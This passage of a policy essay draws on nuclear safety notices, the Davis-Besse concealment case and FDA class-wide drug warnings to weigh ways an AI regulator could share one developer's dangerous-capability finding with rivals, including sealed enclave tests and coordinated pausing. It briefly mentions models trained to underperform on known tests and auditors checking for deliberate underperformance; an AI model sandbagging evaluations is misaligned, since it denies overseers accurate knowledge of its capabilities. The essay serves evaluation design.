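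In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse noticed it tip sideways. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside it. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless-steel lining not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had bulged, and if it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant. A meltdown would probably have followed if the backup systems had also failed. The plant stayed shut for two years.

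The NRC promptly told the other plants about the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Bulletin 2002-01. Lessons from Davis-Besse had failed to reach Three Mile Island after an incident in 1977. This time, Davis-Besse had also ignored many lessons from elsewhere.

### Why the notices were not enough

Between 1980 and early 2002, the NRC issued 17 notices about leaking or corrosive boric acid, and INPO issued 18 documents, mostly on the same subject. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains how a plant could receive all these documents and still lose much of the thickness of its reactor lid.

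Some staff knew the warning signs. In 1998 boric acid had destroyed fasteners on a valve at Davis-Besse, and in May 2001 one of the plant's engineers gave a talk about it at an industry workshop, explaining that red or brown deposits meant steel was corroding. His last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" A year earlier, colleagues had seen red-brown deposits flowing from the reactor lid and had restarted the plant without removing them all. Managers had also, at least 11 times, put off cutting larger inspection openings. The plant's engineering budget had fallen by almost 60% in ten years, adjusted for inflation.

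The NRC seldom checked what plants did with its notices. It had written an inspection procedure for boric acid programmes in 1991, never used it at Davis-Besse, and cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors rarely used it. It considered Davis-Besse a good performer and gave it less attention than other plants.

In its answers to the bulletin, FirstEnergy gave an account of its past inspections that didn't match its own records. Its staff showed the NRC still images of clean nozzles, but not the videotape of the heavy deposits near the middle of the lid. The company later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements (Justice Department, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*). A jury convicted one former manager, David Geisen, over statements he made in response to the bulletin (Justice Department,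 *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*).

The oath allowed the lie to be punished but didn't expose it in time. The NRC task force thought the agency might have discovered the leaks in autumn 2001 if it had reviewed the underlying records itself.

The bulletin was still useful. It led to an earlier and more thorough inspection of the nozzles than FirstEnergy had wanted, and workers found the cavity because they were repairing cracks that the inspection had revealed. An inspection prompted by a problem at Oconee uncovered a worse one at another plant. The NRC had not even considered corrosion of the lid when it agreed to the delay.

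### Keeping INPO's reports from the public

INPO can only collect frank reports if its members trust it to keep them private. Keeping them private became a legal problem once INPO began giving copies to the NRC, an arrangement that Edwards dates to 1982 in an early opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. Critical Mass, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC refused in 1984. In a letter withholding a set of INPO's event reports, the NRC argued that INPO supplied them voluntarily and would be less likely to supply more if the agency released them.

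The full appeals court in Washington agreed with the NRC in August 1992. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that Exemption 4 protects any commercial or financial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The reports contained candid comments from plant employees, and people tend to stop making such comments when they expect them to be published.

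Critical Mass had objected that an agency and an industry could agree to call a submission "voluntary" just to keep it secret, even though the agency had the power to demand it. The majority replied that the Act doesn't oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way gives the public the most information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, and three colleagues dissented.

The ruling has mattered less since 2019, when *Argus Leader* gave compulsory reports similar protection. INPO's reports would almost certainly still qualify, because INPO keeps them private and hands them over on the understanding that the agency will too. A requester's one newer argument rests on a 2016 amendment, which requires an agency to reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. For Exemption 4, at least one appeals court takes that interest to be the supplier's commercial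 interests.

*Critical Mass* is the most useful precedent the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has. If the FMF wrote confidential reports on its members' findings and gave copies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its position would closely resemble that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

### How much of this would work for AI

The NRC could publish nearly everything about Oconee because publication did Duke very little harm. Utilities buy reactors from a few manufacturers and all sell the same electricity, so no competitor could use Duke's welding details to make a better product. A saboteur couldn't do much with the news that certain nozzles crack with age, either. A full account of a dangerous AI capability, however, could help both a rival developer and a criminal.

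The NRC restricts who can read a notice when it would help an attacker. In February 2002 it ordered every operating plant to strengthen its defences against terrorism and withheld the details from the public. A 1980 law lets it label unclassified security details as Safeguards Information, which plants may show only to people who have passed a background check and need to know it. Engineers who meet those conditions can read it without the security clearance that classified information requires. These rules are a closer model for sharing an elicitation method than the Oconee bulletin, although they don't stop a rival from learning a trade secret.

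INPO's incentives would be harder to reproduce than its confidentiality. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, attribute part of the nuclear industry's success to INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk, but warn that some of its mechanisms may not transfer. AI developers have no shared insurer that charges more for a bad grade. They have some reason to fear one another's disasters, which could bring strict rules for everyone. But in June 2026 the government restricted only Anthropic's models, and a developer that expects its rival to take the blame for a disaster may not mind gaining that rival's customers.

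Oil drilling partly tests the idea in an industry whose companies do compete on technology. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the presidential commission considered recommending a body modelled on INPO, alongside strong federal regulation. Claims Journal noted at the time that competition varies by industry. The oil companies set up a safety centre in 2011 but put it inside their lobbying organisation, against the commission's advice. The AI companies planning their own standards body could easily make the same mistake.

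Even in nuclear power, the sense of a common fate may not last as new companies enter the industry. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join INPO, where membership remains voluntary. TerraPower was the first advanced-reactor company to join (ANS's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Meanwhile, the NRC's Ho Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which seems risky to rely on after Davis-Besse.

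The compulsory question is the part most worth copying. Suppose an AI regulator learns from developer A that a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. It could write to B, C and D: "One frontier model now has this ability. Within 14 days, state under oath whether you have tested for it, on which version of your model, with what tools and for how long, and what you found." The letter would reveal that the capability exists, but not how A's testers elicited it. An official who had read A's method could compare it with each reply and identify any developer whose tests were too weak to find the capability.

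That official should also rerun some of the tests and ask for complete transcripts rather than a selection, given what FirstEnergy chose to show the NRC. The schedule would also have to be much tighter. Ten months passed between the discovery at Oconee and the December deadline for inspecting similar plants, longer than open-weight models now take to catch up with leading closed ones. B could also leave a letter from CAISI unanswered, because CAISI, unlike the NRC, has no licence to revoke.

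## How the US drug regulator applies one product's risk to a whole class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, can go further than the NRC does when it questions plant operators. When evidence shows that one or a few drugs carry a serious risk, the FDA can require the same warning on every drug in the class, meaning all drugs that work the same way, even one with no reported cases. Each maker can argue that its product is different.

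### The procedure

Congress gave the FDA this power in 2007, in section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The process starts with "new safety information", which generally means evidence of a serious risk that the agency has learned about since approving the drug. The evidence can come from a trial, reports of side effects, published research or a new analysis of old data. Serious risks include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects.

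FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, explains what happens when the information applies to several makers. Without extensions or appeals, the timetable is roughly this:

| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The FDA writes to every affected maker on the same day, describing the risk and proposing new wording |
| 30 | Each maker must have submitted a revised label or a rebuttal |
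| 60 | Discussions end, on the same date for all makers |
| 75 | The FDA approves the labels it has agreed and can order the remaining makers to change theirs |
| 80 | Last day to appeal against an order |
| 90 | A maker that hasn't appealed must have submitted the label the FDA ordered |

A maker that ignores an order can't lawfully keep shipping the drug across state lines. It also risks fines of up to $250,000 per violation, capped at $1 million per proceeding. Disputes rarely lead to an order. FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists six from the agency's drug centre since the start of 2018, the latest in March 2026.

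In a rebuttal, a maker explains in detail why its label should not change. If the FDA agrees, it excuses that maker and continues with the others. If it disagrees, the two sides argue the point during the discussion period. An order against one maker doesn't delay the new labels for the rest, but one maker's objection can still affect everyone, because the FDA tries to put the same wording on all the labels and may revise its proposal during the process. A trade publication described large classes as one of the agency's biggest headaches under the new power, in an item listed with Pink Sheet's *FDA Safety Labeling Change Guidance Seeks To Ease Class Confusion*.

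Makers of generic copies have less say over label changes. If the original drug is still on the market, the FDA usually settles that drug's label first, then gives generic makers 30 days to adopt the changes.

### A warning extended to a whole class

CAR-T therapy treats some blood cancers with the patient's own T cells, a type of immune cell. The manufacturer uses a modified virus, called a vector, to insert a gene into these cells for a receptor that recognises the cancer, and doctors then return the cells to the patient. If the new gene lands near one that controls growth, it could help turn the T cell cancerous.

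The FDA explained in a November 2023 notice that the labels of CAR-T therapies already carried a class warning about later cancers, and that it had required 15-year follow-up studies when it approved them. By then it had also received reports of such cancers. Drug Topics (2024) gives an early count of 12 T-cell lymphomas: seven after Kymriah, three after Yescarta and one each after Carvykti and Breyanzi.

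By the end of 2023, the FDA knew of 22 T-cell cancers following CAR-T treatment, and more than 27,000 doses had been given in the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Reveals More Details on 22 CAR-T Secondary Cancer Cases*. The cancers followed treatment with five of the six approved CAR-T products. MDedge's *CAR T-Cell* reports that genetic tests found the inserted gene in three of the cancers, and that there were too few cases to link the risk to any particular product.

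On 19 January 2024, the FDA told the makers of all six products to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. In its letter about Carvykti, the FDA (2024) proposed stating that T-cell cancers had occurred after treatment with this class of therapy, "including CARVYKTI". Its first letter about Tecartus used the same wording. Four days later, without giving a reason, the FDA (2024) sent a replacement that left out "including TECARTUS", as BioSpace's *Gilead’s Tecartus Gets Slight Reprieve on FDA List of CAR-T Boxed Warnings* noted. Tecartus still had to carry the boxed warning, and its patient guide had to state that the product can increase the risk of certain cancers.

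The next day, two FDA officials published an article about the 22 cases without naming the products involved. Anyone who compared the letters could guess that Tecartus was the one with no cases. With so few frontier developers, an AI regulator's exception for one of them would be just as revealing.

The case for including Tecartus rested on how it works. In April, the FDA (2024) confirmed that it considered the risk applicable to all six products. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer review in which European regulators reached the same conclusion. By 11 April 2024, they had 38 reports from about 42,500 patients worldwide, or roughly one in 1,000. The reviewers were not surprised that one of the six products still had no reported cases, because the cancer is rare and some products had been given to relatively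 few people. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a product given to 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of producing no cases.

The count alone could not show that the therapy was responsible, because people with the B-cell cancers it treats already have a raised risk of T-cell cancer. Two studies estimated that under 0.15% of them develop one, while the reports after CAR-T amounted to about 0.09% of patients. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many CAR-T patients had been followed only briefly and doctors don't report every case. Tests for the inserted gene provided better evidence, but laboratories had tested only half the tumours.

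| Target and type of vector | Products | Cases | Tumours tested | Tumours made up of cells with the inserted gene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCMA, lentiviral | Abecma, Carvykti | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| CD19, lentiviral | Breyanzi, Kymriah | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| CD19, gamma-retroviral | Tecartus, Yescarta | 16 | 4 | 0 |

All seven positive results came from products with lentiviral vectors. They don't justify a narrower class, because four negative tests are weak evidence that the other kind of vector is safe, and both kinds insert genes into the cell's DNA. Berg and colleagues report no obvious differences between the products and treat the cancers as a class effect. Wrongly including a product in the class would also have done limited harm, because the regulators required a warning and left all six therapies on the market.

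### A warning withdrawn after 14 years

Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) relax the muscles around the airways of people with asthma. They don't treat the underlying inflammation, so patients take an inhaled steroid for that. In a large trial of the LABA salmeterol, 13 of 13,176 patients who took it died of asthma, compared with 3 of 13,179 on a placebo, according to PharmaTimes. Both groups continued their existing asthma treatment, which for some patients included an inhaled steroid. In 2003 the FDA and the drug's maker, GSK, put a boxed warning both on salmeterol sold alone and on Advair, which combines it with a steroid. The FDA later extended it to all LABAs.

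There was already reason to doubt that salmeterol combined with an inhaled steroid was as dangerous as salmeterol alone. *New approach to intermittent and mild asthma therapy* points out that nine of the 13 patients who died were not using an inhaled steroid when they started salmeterol. The drug may have eased their symptoms while the inflammation got worse.

The FDA used its new power to tighten the labels in 2010. GSK (2010) announced on 18 February that it and the other makers had 30 days to accept the changes or explain why they weren't warranted. On 2 June, 104 days later, the FDA ordered GSK and AstraZeneca to make the changes, according to a Reuters report carried by BioSpace, *US FDA Orders New Warnings for GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca PLC Drugs* (2010).

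The next year, the agency required the makers to find out whether adding a LABA to a steroid was dangerous. Each company ran its own trial. Lim explains in *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)* that the trials had similar designs so that the FDA could combine their results. They shared an oversight committee, a data monitoring committee and a panel that judged which hospital stays and deaths were due to asthma. Novartis withdrew its product and stopped its trial early, which left three trials in adults and adolescents and one in children, with 41,297 patients in total.

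In the three trials of older patients combined, 116 of 17,537 patients on a combination had a serious asthma event, compared with 105 of 17,552 on a steroid alone. The rate was 10% higher with the combination, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 44% higher. Each of these trials ruled out a doubling of the risk, as it was designed to do, and the trial in children ruled out a 2.7-fold increase. None could show that there was no increase. The FDA (2017) acknowledged this when it removed the boxed warning from the combinations that December, but it kept the warning on LABAs sold alone.

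The FDA applied the reassuring results to the class too. It removed the warning from Breo Ellipta, although none of the trials had tested its LABA, vilanterol, and from Teva's AirDuo, which has the same active ingredients as Advair. Advair had carried a warning for 14 years. The FDA had been right to suspect LABAs, but it had classed together two kinds of product whose differences probably mattered.

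### Using one company's data without showing it to another

The FDA's letter to a maker normally identifies the source of the new safety information. According to the FDA's draft guide, the agency omits the source if it is another company's confidential commercial information, but still gives the maker a brief description of the risk and the proposed wording. In trade secret terms, the FDA uses one company's data to regulate another without disclosing the data.

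The FDA also treats its notification letters about a single product as confidential. It may publish letters that apply to several products, as it did for CAR-T therapies, and it publishes every order. The public can see the new label whether or not the FDA publishes the letter.

This arrangement makes it harder for B to defend itself. If the evidence comes from A's unpublished trial, B can use its own data to argue that its drug is different, but it can't check A's trial for mistakes. The CAR-T makers could examine some of the evidence against their products, because the FDA keeps a public database of side-effect reports and its officials had described the cases in a medical journal. An AI developer might have nothing to examine, since a dangerous-capability finding can come entirely from a rival's private tests.

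### What would count as a class of AI models

Extending a finding from one product to others requires, among other things, that the products share the cause. For CAR-T, belonging to the class meant that they did. The FDA could judge this because companies have to explain how they make a therapy before they can sell it, so it knew which vector each product used before anyone reported a T-cell cancer. CAISI does not have comparable records for every frontier model.

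The strongest candidate for a class is a group of models built from the same trained parameters, such as an open-weight model and the versions that other companies have adapted from it. These models are like a drug and its generic copies, but they can differ more from one another because further training can add or weaken a capability. Models trained on the same specialised data, or on the outputs of the same model, might also form a class. But a regulator can't identify such a class without knowing how developers trained the models, which is often secret.

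The amount of computing used in training is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to what a model learned. General test scores are probably better. A regulator could put every model that matches A's on science and coding tests in one class, on the theory that the weapons skill came from those abilities. The regulator could reasonably use that class to choose which models to test, but membership would be a poor reason to restrict a model, because even models from one developer can differ sharply, as OpenAI's did on UK AISI's Zero Energy range.

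The FDA relied on class membership partly because testing each drug directly would have been slow. A trial large enough to detect one extra cancer per 1,000 patients needs many thousands of people and years of follow-up. Testers can often check an AI model in days or weeks, although studies with human participants take longer. An AI regulator therefore has less excuse for leaving any model in a class untested, and could use the class mainly to decide which models to test first.

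The regulator would also have to decide whether the class consists of underlying models or finished products. With the asthma drugs, a LABA alone was dangerous, but the trials found no significant increase in risk when patients took it with a steroid. Similarly, a model that could help a beginner make a weapon may be much safer to offer to the public behind strong safeguards. The analogy fails if someone steals the model, because a thief can remove the safeguards. B's product could therefore be outside the class for decisions about public access, while B's underlying model is inside it for decisions about security against theft.

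A printed warning would also work differently for AI, because doctors and patients read a drug label to avoid the side effect, while a criminal who read that certain models help with weapons might seek out those models. The AI equivalent of a class label would be a requirement to run a test or strengthen safeguards, which the regulator could send to developers privately.

### What a rebuttal would require a developer to reveal

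Suppose the regulator tells B that its model belongs to the same class as A's and needs stronger safeguards before release. B's argument in reply determines what it has to reveal.

| B's argument | What B would have to show | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Our model lacks the capability | Test results, transcripts, tools and budget | The tests may have been too weak, and the transcripts may reveal B's elicitation method |
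| We left out the training data that produces it | Records of the data and how B filtered it | These may be among B's most valuable secrets, and the model may have learned the skill elsewhere |
| Our safeguards already block it | How the safeguards work and how attackers have tried to beat them | A leak would help attackers |
| A's finding is wrong | Errors in A's evidence | B probably can't see the evidence |

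The regulator should give most weight to a test of B's model, preferably one the regulator runs itself. B would have to provide access, perhaps to a version without safeguards, but could keep its training data private. Training records are less useful because they only indicate what the model can probably do, though they could help the regulator judge how much to trust a negative test.

If B claims that A's finding is wrong, the regulator could ask an independent expert to check A's evidence for the mistakes B suspects. B would get an answer without seeing the evidence.

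B could also keep everything secret by accepting the requirement. Drug makers have the same choice, and the FDA treats a maker that doesn't reply within 30 days as having given up its chance to discuss the change. A similar rule would let an AI developer decide whether an exemption was worth the disclosure. The rule would be hardest on a developer whose model differs because of a valuable training secret, which is another reason to let B prove its case with a test.

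Drugs stay on sale with their old labels while the FDA and the manufacturers argue over a change. That would be risky for AI if a developer could release an open-weight model on day 10 of a dispute and lose the argument on day 75, since nobody could recall the copies. An AI regulator would need the power to hold the release during the dispute, with much shorter deadlines than the FDA's so that a developer with a good rebuttal didn't lose months.

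## Ways to pass on a finding while withholding the method

A regulator may want developer B to benefit from developer A's elicitation method without B learning it. The regulator can describe the danger and leave B to design a test, limit who at B sees the method, or have someone outside B run the method on B's model. The choice affects how likely B is to miss the capability and how many people could leak the method.

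### Notices and required tests

The regulator can send every developer a bare notice, which states only that a frontier model can now do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A notice like this can go out quickly. UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. CEPA writes that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", but the simulated company network the model had broken into was weakly defended. Such misunderstandings are more likely when a notice leaves out the test conditions, and they could lead a developer to test for the wrong thing.

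The regulator could also order B to run a particular test, such as giving its model several days and note-keeping software to break into a defended network. B's engineers would have to build the test from a description. AISI says earlier joint exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". B could therefore follow the order faithfully and still run a weaker test than A did.

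The order may also reveal the method. If A's discovery was the note-keeping software, B learns of it from the order. The regulator could include the software in a long list of tests that every developer has to run, so that B couldn't tell which test came from A. But B would find out which one mattered if its model did much better with the software.

### Distribution labels

A sender can label each part of a finding to limit how widely recipients may share it. Cybersecurity teams already do this with the *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP), a standard from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) that defines four labels and a stricter version of one of them.

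| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | What A might send under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Nobody | The full method, to named testers |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | The test conditions and detailed scores |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Signs that somebody is misusing the capability |
| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not in public | News that a frontier model has passed a named weapons test |
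| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A general warning |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the sender's explicit permission. The labels are quick to apply, and security staff at AI companies probably know them already.

Traffic Light Protocol labels are weak protection for an elicitation method. The protocol has no rules on encryption or storage, and it controls who may see information but not what they may do with it. A rival developer's safety team could obey an AMBER label and still use the sender's method to improve a product, unless the sender added a restriction on use. The labels also aren't meant to affect freedom-of-information law, so an agency couldn't refuse a request just because a document was marked RED.

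A tester who receives the method under RED also can't ask a colleague to help run it. If the sender marks a finding GREEN without defining the community, recipients should assume it means cybersecurity and defence specialists, who are the wrong audience for a finding about biology.

Someone still has to decide which label each part gets. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* proposes that the two institutes share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The rules for these decisions could be public even when the information isn't. Four Comcast employees make this argument in an essay for Aspen Digital, which calls for publishing the criteria for early access to powerful hacking models but not sensitive technical details.

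### A separated team inside each company

B could let a few employees see A's method and keep them away from product work. Companies do something similar when they need to examine a competitor's confidential records before a merger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "clean teams", whose members see the information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They work in "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces.

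A clean team of six at B might receive A's method on monitored computers, run it on B's model and tell the people who decide on releases only whether the model had crossed the threshold. This would help enforce the Frontier Model Forum's rule that members may use shared information for safety tests but not to build better products.

The arrangement would be harder to maintain than in a merger, where separation is needed only until the deal closes or collapses. B's team would keep receiving findings for years, and its members would eventually want other jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who move to or from the industry, and B could require one before a tester joins a product team.

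### One tester for every developer

An outside tester can run A's method on B's model without anyone at B seeing the method. The tester could be a government body like UK AISI, which already tests rival developers' models. Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic mentions their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

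Developers might more readily accept an independent evaluator under contract to each of them, because it couldn't restrict their models. Each contract would need two unusual terms. The developer would have to let the evaluator use its elicitation methods on the other clients' models, and it would receive results only for its own. Each developer would then have a reason to contribute its methods, since its own models would be tested with its rivals' methods. A developer with much better methods than its rivals would still lose by joining, so a regulator might have to make participation compulsory.

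How much an evaluator can find depends on its access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors query the model from outside for a few weeks to a few months, and can have the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this costs $300,000 to $600,000 per company, so testing four of A's rivals would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. At the second level, auditors spend months on the work, repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. This might cost $1 million or more per company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the second level would be achievable by the middle of the year with enough investment, but that the top two weren't yet feasible.

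A lowest-level audit can miss capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation. An evaluator that already had A's method could avoid much of this problem if the method needed only outside queries. If the method included fine-tuning, B would have to give the evaluator deeper access.

Deeper access exposes B's secrets to the tester. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of the business. B could also keep the model on its own computers, so that a thief who broke into the tester's systems wouldn't get it.

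The main objection to a shared outside tester is that a thief might get every developer's elicitation methods from it. Having a separate team at each developer doesn't solve this, because every team would hold the methods too. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 21% with six people at each of four rivals, and about 6% with six people at one outside tester. The tester would attract more determined thieves than any single team, which would narrow the gap, but one place is easier to guard well than four.

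### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a failed test at one developer would lead the others to stop work. Felstead sets out the five steps of this "coordinated pausing":

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If A's model fails, meaning that it has such a capability, A stops training and fine-tuning it. A also stops developing and deploying similar models and doesn't publish related research.
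3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same precautions with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes work only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who has to tell whom.

| Version | Who tells B about the failure | Why B pauses |
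| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | A, if it chooses to | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A, under a contract with the other developers | The same contract |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | B's own contract with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | Whoever the law makes responsible | The law |

In the mutual-auditor version, the auditor tests every frontier model that developers A and B build and tells B when another developer's model has failed a set of tests, so A and B don't have to speak to each other. B needs to know which of its own models to pause, but it doesn't need A's method. The ban on publishing related research also helps keep the method from spreading.

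B can't judge whether its model is similar to A's without knowing a good deal about A's model, and similar models can have very different abilities, as OpenAI's did on UK AISI's hardest cyber range. In the earlier made-up example, 100 developers are in B's position and half of their models have the dangerous capability. If all 100 developers paused because A's model had failed, 50 would pause unnecessarily. If the auditor instead ran A's method on all 100 models, it would detect the capability in 45 and miss it in 5, and the 50 harmless models could continue.

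An auditor with access to everyone's models could therefore respond to A's failure by testing B's model, and ask B to pause only if that model failed too. This would also answer Felstead's antitrust concern about the mutual auditor, because one company's failure would no longer restrict another's output. The auditor would have less influence over a developer that refused testing, so a legal requirement would still be necessary for such developers.

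### Sealed tests

An outside test usually risks exposing either the tester's prompts or B's model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the tester's secrets particularly badly. Another reason to hide the test from B is that a developer who knows the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

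A sealed test protects both sides by running in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how to build one. Applied to A's method and B's model, it would work roughly like this:

1. B prepares its model, and the tester prepares the prompts and the code that runs the test. They can exchange mock versions to check that everything fits together.
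2. One of them starts the enclave, which runs software that both have agreed on.
3. The chip produces a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. B and the tester each check the fingerprint before they send anything.
4. Both upload their files in encrypted form. They can hide parts of their code from each other, but the hidden parts may only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
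5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whomever they chose and shuts down.

B and the tester don't have to trust each other with their files, but both must trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude against them.

An early trial in 2024 involved UK AISI and Anthropic, with software from OpenMined, a non-profit. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. The computation took little more than one, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial as proof that a government and a company can jointly control a test. That is fair, but neither side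 had anything to lose because the trial didn't protect real confidential assets, as OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Two pilots announced in August 2026 tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind say that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used reserved prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts on harmful content.

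Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too difficult to rewrite in time, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence about what the enclave was running. That may be acceptable for a pilot, but if a regulator wanted to run OpenAI's method on a Google model, OpenAI would have good reason to want somebody else to sign and verify that evidence. The choice of host matters because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing and build frontier models.

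Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in one system, including eight that might have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. The system loaded some settings after fingerprinting its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added code that the fingerprint didn't cover. A sealed test would need a similar review before anyone trusted it with a weapons method.

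The pilots used a single graphics processor and tested the model by sending it prompts. The largest frontier models need many processors, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model, according to the 2024 trial's report. Nobody has shown a sealed test in which a frontier model works for days with tools, or in which the tester fine-tunes it first, and a valuable elicitation method may involve both. CAISI is working on the general problem, and in March it signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests in which the model, the data or the questions have to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

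If B's model failed a sealed test, even a perfect one, B wouldn't know what to fix. The tester could describe the dangerous ability and repeat the test after B had strengthened its safeguards. It should limit the number of repeats, since B could otherwise work out the method by changing one thing at a time.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below assume that A has already given its method to the regulator or tester. The exception is the separated team, which receives the method from A or through a forum.

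| Design | What B learns | What the regulator learns | Risk of spreading the capability | Trade secret exposure | Antitrust exposure | Chance of missing the capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare notice | That the capability exists | Whatever B reports back | Low | Low | Low if the regulator sends it | High |
| Notice with a required test | Part of the method | B's result | Moderate | Moderate for A | Low | Moderate |
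| Regulator runs the method | Its own result, and any prompts in its logs | B's result and how the testers got it | Low to moderate | The regulator may see secrets of both companies | Low | Low |
| Independent evaluator | The same | Whatever the contracts allow | Low to moderate | The evaluator may see secrets of both companies | Low, unless A's failure makes B pause | Low |
| Separated team | The whole method, inside the team | B's result, if B reports it | Moderate to high | High for A | Moderate if A and B deal directly | Low if the team is skilled |
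| Sealed test | Its own result | B's result, if the parties agree | Low | Low if the enclave is secure | Low | Low if the whole method fits in the enclave |
| TLP labels | Depends on what A sends | Depends on what A sends | Depends on whether recipients obey | Moderate to high for a method | Same as for the unlabelled message | Depends on what A sends |

The same 100 developers can illustrate how much the last column matters. Suppose a test B builds from the regulator's description detects the capability 60% of the time, halfway between B's old test and A's method.

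| Design | Detection rate | Dangerous models missed | Share of negative results that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare notice, after which B runs its old test | 30% | 35 | 41% |
| Required test that B builds from a description | 60% | 20 | 29% |
| Sealed test with A's full method | 90% | 5 | 9% |

A described test would catch 15 more dangerous models than a bare notice, and the sealed test would catch another 15. The sealed test would lose that advantage if the enclave couldn't run the fine-tuning in A's method and the detection rate fell to 60% as a result. It would still hide the method from B, but an evaluator working at B's offices would then probably be the better choice.

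The regulator could combine designs. It could send a bare notice on the day it confirmed A's finding, ask developers to hold any imminent release, and then have a tester run A's method on each model. B could start looking for the problem immediately, and nobody would have to rely on B's old test for long.

There are so few frontier developers that B could probably guess whose model had prompted the notice. A tester that examined every model on a fixed schedule could prevent this by telling B only about B's own model. When the danger is too urgent to wait for the next round of testing, A may have to accept that its rivals will guess. They would often find out anyway when A released the model and published its system card.
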